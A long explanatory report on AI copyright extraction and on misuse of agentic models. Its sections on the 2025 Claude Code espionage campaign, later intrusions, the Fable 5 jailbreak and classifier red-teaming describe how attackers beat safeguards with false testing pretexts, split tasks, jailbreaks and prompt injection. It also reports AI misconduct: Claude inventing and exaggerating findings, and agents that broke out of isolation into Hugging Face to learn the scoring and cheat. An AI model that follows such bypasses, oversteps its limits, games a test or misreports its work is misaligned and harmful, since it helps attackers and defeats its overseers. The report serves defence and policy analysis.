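More than a hundred copyright cases over generative AI are pending. In 2025, federal judges in California ruled for Meta and largely for Anthropic on whether training on books was fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. According to Ahmed and colleagues, both judges noted that the plaintiffs had brought no compelling evidence that the models could output substantial parts of their books. The January study supplies that kind of evidence for a few titles. It would not automatically help other authors, because each must show that a model memorised their own book. The lead plaintiff against Meta was Richard Kadrey, whose *Sandman Slim* could not be recovered from Llama.

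Cooper wrote in September 2026 that current and prospective plaintiffs had been asking about *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which they wanted to cite in court. Defendants could easily challenge the paper's coverage figures, but they would find it much harder to challenge the January study's longer matches and its control.

### Deliberate effort and ordinary use

AI companies can reply that nobody uses a chatbot this way. Ahmed and colleagues set out to recover books, broke through safeguards on two of the models and sent hundreds of requests. Extraction is also a poor way to avoid buying a novel. The *Harry Potter* text from Claude cost $120, far more than the book. The text from Gemini was cheap, but it lacked about a quarter of the novel and contained some 15,000 words that didn't match it, so a reader would need the original to tell which parts were genuine.

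The reply is weaker for Grok, which continued the book when asked, at about the price of a paperback. It fails for the song lyrics, because a lyric fits into a single answer and asking a chatbot for one is ordinary use. The Munich court also held that simple prompts do not shift liability to the user, as Thyagarajan reports in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*. Short works are therefore probably more exposed than books in everyday use, even though extracting a book is more spectacular.

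Nobody knows how often models recite training text to users who did not ask for it. Lemley and Cooper say researchers have rarely studied this. The companies' claim about ordinary use is therefore largely untested for shorter passages, though it is plausible for whole novels.

The effort needed to extract a book may still help the companies in an American court. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a judge could treat a copy as too trivial to matter if users can hardly access it, which would favour companies with good filters. The maker of an open model would have more trouble with that argument, because anyone who downloads Llama 3.1 70B runs it without Meta's filters and needs only the opening of the book as a prompt.

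## The espionage campaign run through Claude Code in 2025

A model that can run programs can harm people who have never used it. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its agent for programmers, to break into companies and government agencies. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, and described the campaign as the first documented cyberattack that AI had carried out at scale with little human involvement.

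### Thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

The group attacked roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but named no victims.

The human operators chose the targets. Their custom software then gave Claude one job after another, from surveying a network to sorting stolen data, for several targets at once. Claude did these jobs mostly with standard security tools that anyone can download. The operators had to approve the first attack on a system, the use of stolen passwords to get further into a network, and the final theft of data.

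### How Anthropic estimated the model's share

Based on the speed, number and pattern of the requests, Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work and people did the rest. At the peak, the group's software sent Claude thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic's shorter post about the campaign at first said "thousands of requests per second", but the company corrected this the next day.

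Nobody could have typed the requests by hand at that speed. The speed is weaker evidence of how much of the judgement was Claude's, because a simple script can also send several requests per second.

The full report gives two more informative examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and the person spent five to twenty minutes. In both examples, the person's share of the total time was between about 1% and 14%.

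None of these figures appears to include the work of building the software. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that this was the hardest part and that people did it, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Suppose Claude did 85% of the work of running the attacks, and building the software took b times as much work as running them. Claude's share of the whole campaign would then be

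0.85 / (1 + b)

If the two took equal effort, that is about 43%. Nobody outside the group knows b, but it falls with every target the attackers add, because they had to build the software only once. The 80–90% figure is therefore a reasonable guide to how little human effort the group would need to attack one more organisation, but a poor guide to how much of the campaign happened without people.

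Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that studies such risks, gave a more useful estimate at a congressional hearing in December. He said that Claude had let one operator do the work of a ten-person team, though he called this estimate preliminary too (transcript, House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

### A false purpose and harmless-looking pieces

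Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks. The operators got around this by claiming to work for legitimate security companies testing their clients' defences. They also divided the campaign into small technical tasks that looked harmless individually and spread them over many accounts, so that no copy of the model processed the whole campaign.

Unlike many of the jailbreaks that Wei and colleagues tested, this approach did not depend on strangely worded input. The operators' story was believable because many of Claude's customers do such work. Companies pay testers to break into their systems so they can fix the weaknesses, and Graham said defenders use many of the same tools this group used.

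A hired security tester and a spy posing as one can send the same request. A more cautious model can therefore stop more spies only by turning away more testers, as with Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's forged approvals. Refusing everyone would also leave the weaknesses in place for attackers to exploit with other tools. Anthropic gives a similar reason for continuing to release such models, and says its investigators relied heavily on Claude to analyse the campaign.

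Dividing the work hides evidence that would otherwise accumulate. Suppose one in 1,000 customers who ask for security work is an attacker, and that each of ten tasks is twice as common among attackers as among honest testers. If the tasks are otherwise unrelated, then after a provider has seen n of them from the same customer,

odds of an attacker = (1/999) × 2ⁿ

One task raises the probability that an account is malicious from 0.1% to 0.2%, which is too low to justify a ban. All ten raise it to about 51%. If the attacker uses ten accounts for one task each, every account stays at 0.2% unless the provider can link them. GTG-1002 made its accounts harder to link by sending its traffic through a network that disguised its origin.

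The model cannot check a contract, but the provider could do so before giving a customer access. IAPS, a policy think tank, recommends a similar approach in *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, in which developers give defenders such as security firms and operators of critical infrastructure earlier or fuller access to advanced models. Such checks would supply evidence that the request itself lacks, but they would also burden small security firms and independent researchers, who may have no obvious way to prove what they do.

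### What slowed the attackers and what stopped them

Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle is probably smaller in hacking than in many other jobs, because an attacker can test a password by trying it, though checking whether a document is really secret takes longer.

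Graham also said that the campaign used no fundamentally new techniques. IAPS concludes that the group used AI to exploit existing gaps, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, at greater scale, and that good basic security still works.

Anthropic uses several systems to detect suspicious use, including classifiers for hacking. Within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, one of these systems triggered an alert and staff began to investigate. Over the next ten days, they banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic later improved its classifiers and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

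The investigation took two weeks, which is fast for an espionage case, but an agent can get into a system in an afternoon. Some accounts may have stayed active for more than three weeks. Banning the accounts did not remove the spies from networks they had already entered, and Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access on to other teams.

### Doubts about the evidence

Many security specialists were unimpressed. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. He added that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Daniel Card dismissed the announcement as a marketing stunt, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic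 reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others that have agreements with it. That helps those organisations defend themselves, but it doesn't let anyone else verify Anthropic's account. According to SC Media, published indicators, third-party confirmation and government statements usually support a claim of this size. MITRE, an American research organisation, includes the campaign in its public catalogue of attacks, but the entry follows Anthropic's description so closely that it adds little independent support.

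Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had actually sped up, how often people had stepped in and how reliable the results were. Anthropic has only partly answered these questions with its worked examples. Klein told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic", and Anthropic's diagram shows at least four steps at which a person checked Claude's output. In a November letter to the company, members of Congress asked about a "partially autonomous" operation, the label used in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). That description fits the evidence better than Anthropic's claim of an attack "largely executed without human intervention".

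Anthropic also stood to gain from the report. Claiming that its product can do the work of ten hackers advertises the product, and the company used the report to recommend AI to security teams. At the hearing, Graham also argued for keeping advanced chips out of China. But Anthropic disclosed in the same report that its safeguards failed, that spies used its product to break into government agencies, and that Claude made things up. A company is unlikely to invent all that for publicity. Anthropic's interests are therefore more reason to distrust the report's dramatic wording than to doubt that the campaign took place.

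The case for blaming China is harder to judge. Graham cited the infrastructure that hid the attackers, targets that matched known Chinese interests, and working hours that followed the Chinese day, including lunch breaks and public holidays. The hours suggest the attackers' time zone and holiday calendar but do not identify their employer, and the attackers could have faked them. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not disclose.

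Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese spies would use a closely watched American model when they could run their own. She suggested they wanted to be noticed, as a message to Washington. Graham said the group probably chose Claude because it was good at programming and at working as an agent.

### Intrusions reported in 2026

The Israeli startup Gambit Security reported the next large case on 25 February 2026. It said that a hacker had used Claude to steal 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government bodies. The data included documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, more than Mexico's population. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Gambit found the hacker's conversations with Claude while searching publicly available material for signs of attacks.

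The cover story was again legitimate testing. The hacker claimed to be after a bug bounty, a reward that organisations pay to outsiders who find flaws in their systems. When the hacker asked Claude to delete logs, it objected that honest bounty hunters have to document their actions. The hacker eventually got past this objection, though Claude kept refusing some requests during the attack.

Gambit later counted nine compromised agencies and found that Claude Code had executed about 75% of the remote commands, according to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*. The share of commands is a clearer measure than Anthropic's share of "tactical work" because anyone with the logs could repeat the count, though it gives equal weight to trivial and decisive commands.

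Some organizations disputed Gambit's account. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied having been breached. Gambit said ChatGPT had helped when Claude got stuck, but OpenAI said its models had refused. Gambit also published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. But Anthropic investigated, acknowledged that the hacker had jailbroken Claude, and banned the accounts. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has separately tracked activity that it connects with the case. The public evidence is therefore better than for the 2025 campaign, for which nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic.

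Amazon reported the same month that a small group had broken into more than 600 firewall devices in dozens of countries with the help of widely available AI tools.

Most of the later cases come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. The report states that the way of working seen in the 2025 campaign "has now proliferated across every class of actors" that the company investigated.

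| Attackers | Targets | Reported result | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-linked spies | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Mail from drone suppliers; over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency | Most stages, including changing malware that security products had detected |
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Software companies, an airline and others | In one theft, login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours | Nearly all of the work in that theft |
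| Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Student data and citizens' records; over a dozen possible new software flaws in one month | A continuous search for flaws, and intrusion attempts |
| French-speaking hacktivist | European parties, media and think tanks | About 140,000 records that included political opinions | Scouting targets and writing attack code |

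In these operations, people typically still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen, as they had in 2025. The 34-hour theft suggests that invented findings had become less of an obstacle, although Anthropic does not say how often its models were wrong.

This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise. According to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026), most security experts welcomed the report, but it gives no figures for the overall scale of misuse. Microsoft had separately investigated the Russian group's attacks on hotel Wi-Fi and traced them to part of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence. Microsoft's findings corroborate the intrusions but not how much of the work Claude did.

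Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, and says they are not typical. An earlier Anthropic study covered 832 cases, but GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* explains that these were only the banned accounts about which the company had enough detail. The cases from 2026 make it very likely that agents now do much of the work in some real intrusions, but they cannot establish how common this is, and they leave most of Easterly's questions unanswered.

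Better figures depend on companies that have little reason to publish them. David Agranovich, who works on security at Google, pointed out that the public knew about these attacks only because Anthropic had investigated them. He warned that companies will stop disclosing such attacks if nobody rewards or requires it.

### Stolen accounts and a real prompt injection

Several attackers used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely with such keys, and one ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The customer paid for the usage, and the requests appeared to come from a legitimate business. This weakens the case for relying on verified customers, because a spy with a stolen key would be trusted as if they were its owner. Providers would also have to notice when a familiar account starts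 behaving differently.

A Russian-speaking criminal used prompt injection against a system that an AI company ran for automated evaluations, and got its credentials, including keys for models from several providers. The attacker then tried similar methods on roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, but failed to reach the intended target, an unreleased Claude model. There are few other recorded cases of a criminal using prompt injection to steal something from a real victim.

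### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing models, without any outsider deceiving them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents taking a hacking test had communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Many recognised that this went beyond their task. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. The investigators saw only part of the activity and used AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the very long transcripts, so the details are less certain than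 the overall course of events. Checking customers' identities or spotting false cover stories could not have prevented this break-in, because the agents were working for their own developer.

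## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 after a jailbreak in 2026

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic shut off its most capable public model, Claude Fable 5, three days after releasing it. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak that made the model identify software flaws, and the US government had then ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new safety classifier. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the classifier blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases".

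### One model with two names

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. In April Anthropic gave an earlier model of this class, Mythos Preview, only to selected companies that defend important software, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws. In June Anthropic gave those companies Mythos 5, which doesn't have the restrictions on hacking, and released Fable 5 to the public with those restrictions in place.

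The restrictions matter because the underlying model is so capable. Anthropic's system card for the June release describes a test in which models had to turn known Firefox crashes into working attacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials, while Claude Opus 4.8, the best model available to the public before Fable 5, succeeded in 8.8%.

A probe first screens each exchange with Fable 5 by reading the model's internal activity. If the probe flags the exchange, a separate language model examines it, and the system blocks or allows it based on both results. When an exchange is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal with a reason, unless they have opted into this fallback.

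The classifiers screen for hacking, biology and chemistry, attempts to train a rival model on Claude's answers, and work on building frontier AI models. Anthropic at first handled this last category differently, by having Fable 5 give users worse answers without telling them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the backlash led Anthropic to switch to a visible fallback within days.

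Besides using classifiers, Anthropic trains the model to refuse, looks for patterns of misuse afterwards and, for this class of model, keeps all customer traffic for 30 days. At launch, Anthropic warned that preventing every jailbreak was probably impossible and said it aimed to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough to catch.

### From release to shutdown

The dates and times below come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and later announcements by Anthropic and the Commerce Department. Times are US Eastern.

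| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon tells senior officials about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the export-control directive |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access |
| 26 June | The government lets approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
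| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with the new classifier |

The directive, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a government licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

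Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country also counts as an export. The order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

The two sides disagree about the hours before the letter. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details, only the demand to take the model down. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for more time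 and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model. These accounts are compatible, since Amodei could have declined to withdraw the model within 90 minutes and still been willing to fix it.

### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic says that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work and none of the abilities unique to Mythos.

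Officials described a much worse problem. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Axios reported only that at least five other companies had called officials, and that Amazon had reached "portions" of Mythos that threatened national security. According to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, officials felt Amazon's findings gave them "proof".

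The public evidence favours Anthropic's account. The company has an interest in playing the problem down, but it named the models it had tested, and Amazon has the original report and could contradict it. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. She said models have to help defenders in exactly this way. Officials have published no evidence for the claim about full hacking abilities.

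Anthropic's comparison shows that other models could produce what Amazon obtained, but it does not rule out that the technique could have produced more. A bypass that works on an easy task might also work on a hard one. Anthropic thinks this one could not, because its classifiers have a "safety margin". They deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak may get some of these through without unlocking the dangerous ones.

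AI companies had no agreed way to settle such an argument. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since proposed scoring a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first two if Anthropic's tests are right. It might score higher on ease of use, since Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak was relatively simple. Anthropic's case therefore depends heavily on the claim that other models could do the same.

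Anthropic's later policy is consistent with that claim. According to its system card, Fable 5.1, released in September, will look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user. It still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers more often need. The newer model therefore probably provides on request most of what Amazon's researchers obtained through a jailbreak in June.

### Training a classifier from written rules

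Anthropic's classifiers were developed from a method described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The researchers wrote a "constitution", a set of rules defining harmful and acceptable content, and used it to generate large numbers of artificial training examples. They varied the examples to resemble known jailbreaks and added many harmless ones to reduce false alarms. When the rules change, developers can generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

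That system had an output classifier, which checked the answer as the model wrote it, and an input classifier, which checked the user's input for attempts to get around the output classifier. The design was weak because an answer can look harmless when read without the question.

Perez and Sharma (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore trained classifiers to judge each answer in the context of the whole conversation. This takes more computing power, so they screened all traffic with classifiers that need little of it and sent only suspicious exchanges to more demanding ones. They also added probes. The final system used one-fortieth as much computing power as their first version of the conversation classifier, and it refused 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would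 give.

Fable 5's hacking classifiers follow the same two-stage design. Anthropic started with examples of harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and repeatedly added new attacks written by an automated attacker. It gave extra weight to long tasks carried out by agents, because these allow large-scale misuse.

Before release, several groups tried to break the safeguards:

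| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public contest, using Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for a single, simpler task |
| Private contest on Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| UK AI Security Institute, on Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs, mostly on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | A working attack on a Firefox flaw |
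| Anthropic's automated attacker, on Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short hacking tasks completed |

The contest results are less reassuring than they seem, because participants could not automate their attacks through the programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block, as a real attacker might. Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind, and it completed 57% of the same tasks on Opus 4.8 with that model's ordinary safeguards. Fable 5 was clearly harder to misuse than its predecessor, but the British institute got some harmful answers from it within hours, so a jailbreak within days of release was not surprising.

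### What "over 99%" promises

The figure of "over 99%" applies to the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic had that report while training the new classifier, so the result shows that the company repaired a known fault. It does not measure how often the classifier would stop an unreported technique. Anthropic does not say how many attempts or variations it tested.

Even with the old technique, an attacker could get through by trying repeatedly, because a 1% chance per attempt adds up. Anthropic says the answers in those cases would not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and it might notice and ban an account that kept triggering blocks. The remaining risk from this technique is therefore small, especially if the technique never unlocked much.

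An attacker who adapts would change the technique and start again with an unknown chance of success, so the useful measure is how much skilled work each new bypass takes. Trajectory Labs' five days are informative because it already had an attack that worked on an earlier version of the safeguards and had to rebuild it for the version Anthropic launched. Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". That much resistance is valuable if the company can detect a successful attack and close the gap quickly, but it is a much weaker claim than 99% protection.

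Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that officials had wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, but that many AI security experts consider every current model open to some form of jailbreak. The government eventually applied a more realistic standard and lifted the controls after Anthropic had blocked one technique and promised closer cooperation.

### One harmful request in 100,000

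A classifier that screens millions of people will mostly stop innocent ones, even if it is very accurate. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is harmful, and that the classifier catches 99% of harmful requests but also blocks 1% of harmless ones. Among 10 million requests, 100 are harmful, and the classifier catches 99 of them. It also blocks about 100,000 harmless requests. The share of blocked requests that are harmful is

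99 / (99 + 99,999) ≈ 0.1%

so it stops about 1,000 innocent requests for every harmful one. In general, if a share h of requests is harmful, and the classifier catches a share t of these and wrongly blocks a share f of the rest, then

P(harmful | blocked) = h × t / (h × t + (1 − h) × f)

Reducing false alarms would raise the share of blocked requests that are harmful far more than catching the last harmful request would. At the 0.05% refusal rate that Perez and Sharma reported, the classifier would block about 5,000 harmless requests instead of 100,000, and roughly one in 50 blocked requests would be harmful. That share is still far too low to justify banning someone over a single block.

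The same arithmetic explains why Anthropic screens in two stages. Suppose a probe that uses little compute flags 2% of harmless requests, and a more careful model that uses more compute clears 95% of those. The system then blocks only 0.1% of harmless requests, and the second model reads only about 2% of the traffic. But a harmful request escapes if either stage misses it. If each stage catches 99% of harmful requests, and their mistakes are unrelated, the two together catch about 98%.

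It also explains why blocked requests went to a weaker model, since a weaker model's answer does less damage than a refusal when nearly everyone a classifier stops is innocent. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. If a typical session had 20 requests and the interventions were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. Not all of these interventions were mistakes, because Anthropic had chosen to block whole subjects that both attackers and honest professionals ask about.

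### What the safeguards cost

The filters affected biologists most. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Understanding AI used the question "What is protein?" to illustrate how strict the filters were. In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this reduced biology fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional drug research.

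Fable 5 was less useful to programmers after it returned. Anthropic admitted that the classifier it added in July flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The company also says that Amazon's jailbreak was not dangerous. If so, it made the product worse for many customers just to block a harmless jailbreak. The September release partly fixed this. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the hacking safeguards on Fable 5.1 produce 60% fewer false alarms.

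Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are again one model with different safeguards, so comparing their benchmark scores shows how much the safeguards still reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult technical tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The tasks cover subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs, and paddo points out that none is about hacking. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance could explain some of the difference, but Anthropic attributes it to tasks on which an earlier, less precise version of the safeguards intervened.

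A fallback can also make the system less safe. According to paddo, Anthropic found that the older models answer some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. In prompt injection tests, most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came through the fallback. The older model is worse at hacking, so its help is less dangerous, but a plain refusal would be safer still. One solution would be to refuse clearly harmful requests and use the fallback only for doubtful ones, though a classifier would have to tell the two apart reliably.

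### The case for and against the order

The best argument for the government comes from Anthropic's own warnings. The company had kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking abilities and said that safeguards made Fable 5 safe to release. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argues that if people could easily bypass those safeguards, the model could pose the kind of risk that would lead governments to intervene with other technologies. On 12 June officials had a warning from a company that knew the model well and had invested billions in Anthropic. They could not know how much more the technique would get the model to do, and they could reverse a pause but not a serious cyberattack.

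These are good reasons for a short pause while experts examined the report, but the order went well beyond that and was badly suited to the problem. It prohibited use by foreigners, so if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak without violating the order. It also covered Mythos 5, whose hacking safeguards Anthropic had already lifted for its partners, so bypassing Fable 5's classifiers gave those partners no new abilities.

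Both features make more sense if the government was also worried about who had access to Mythos. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports such a concern, though Anthropic says officials did not raise it in their conversations about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list the government had approved, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as referring to "diversion risks", the danger that technology reaches the wrong people, when he withdrew the controls.

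Some observers suspected retaliation instead, because Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Sacks denied any connection, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. The suspicion was bound to arise because the letter gave no reasons, and the public record does not settle the matter.

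The legal basis was also uncertain. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Just Security notes that such letters usually concern dealings with particular customers, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The Harvard Law Review published an essay on whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", and that it relied on powers never designed for AI systems open to the public. Herrera and Nolan also raise free speech concerns, since courts have treated published code as protected speech. No court has ruled on the order, and its withdrawal after 18 days makes a ruling less likely.

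Anthropic objected that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments", since every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. This is a convincing criticism of the standard the government seemed to apply, but some jailbreaks might still justify a recall. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law. The shutdown also deprived defenders of a useful tool, and Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that it would teach foreign customers not to depend on American AI.

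Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau at the Commerce Department, defended the decision before Congress in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation makes such assessments. Anthropic says researchers from that centre tested both the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, either the evaluation behind the order was based on something other than the strength of the safeguards, or the centre reached its view only afterwards.

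Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said the rules did not require a review. Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, but Kessler told lawmakers that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part.

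## One model tested for many kinds of misuse: Claude Mythos 5.1

The dispute over Fable 5 concerned one kind of help, finding flaws in software. People could also misuse the model to write propaganda, operate a computer or plan laboratory work. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic published misuse tests of the model's successor in all these fields. Most of the tests used Claude Mythos 5.1, which is available to the public as Fable 5.1, with more safeguards.

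### Ability, willingness and effect

A model may be able to do something harmful but refuse, or it may agree and do it badly. Even if it agrees and does it well, the person asking might have managed without it. Suppose that N people try to use a model for a certain harmful purpose, and that it helps in a share w of cases. Let s₁ be their chance of success with its help and s₀ their chance without it. The number of extra successes is then

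N × w × (s₁ − s₀)

Refusal tests estimate w, the model's willingness. Ability tests, which are usually run in a simulated setting, give some idea of s₁. Few tests measure s₀, and nobody knows N.

Anthropic measured the finished model's willingness to help with misuse with its production classifiers switched off. For the influence campaign tests and much of the biology testing, it used a "helpful-only" version with less training to refuse, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do.

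| Test | What it measures | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious coding requests refused | Willingness | 90.3% | 90.7% | 83.6% |
| Permitted security requests carried out | Willingness | 98.4% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| Harmful computer tasks refused | Willingness | 85.71% | 85.71% | 93.75% |
| Harmful chat requests handled safely | Willingness | 94.67% | 97.09% | 96.34% |
| Simulated campaign to suppress votes, out of 32 | Ability | 29.5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
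| Simulated campaign to inflame social divisions, out of 32 | Ability | 28.5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Firefox trials that ended in a working attack | Ability | 98.0% | 88.4% | 52.4% |

Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on every ability test in the table but was no more likely to refuse. If that pattern continues, each failure to refuse will be more dangerous, and the classifiers around the model will have to compensate.

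### What the model agrees to do

The coding test had 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware or software to secretly monitor someone, and 61 permitted ones, such as testing a website for weaknesses. Anthropic needed both sets because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the malicious ones. It ran each request ten times in Claude Code, and Mythos 5.1 failed to refuse about 59 of the 610 malicious attempts. The score counts only refusals, so it does not show how many of those 59 produced anything that worked. The gap between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 amounts to about four of the 61 requests, which is weak evidence that either is safer.

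In the computer test, the model controlled an isolated machine and refused 96 of 112 tasks involving surveillance, harmful content or large-scale abuse. This refusal rate is lower than in coding, possibly because collecting information about a person takes many clicks that each look harmless.

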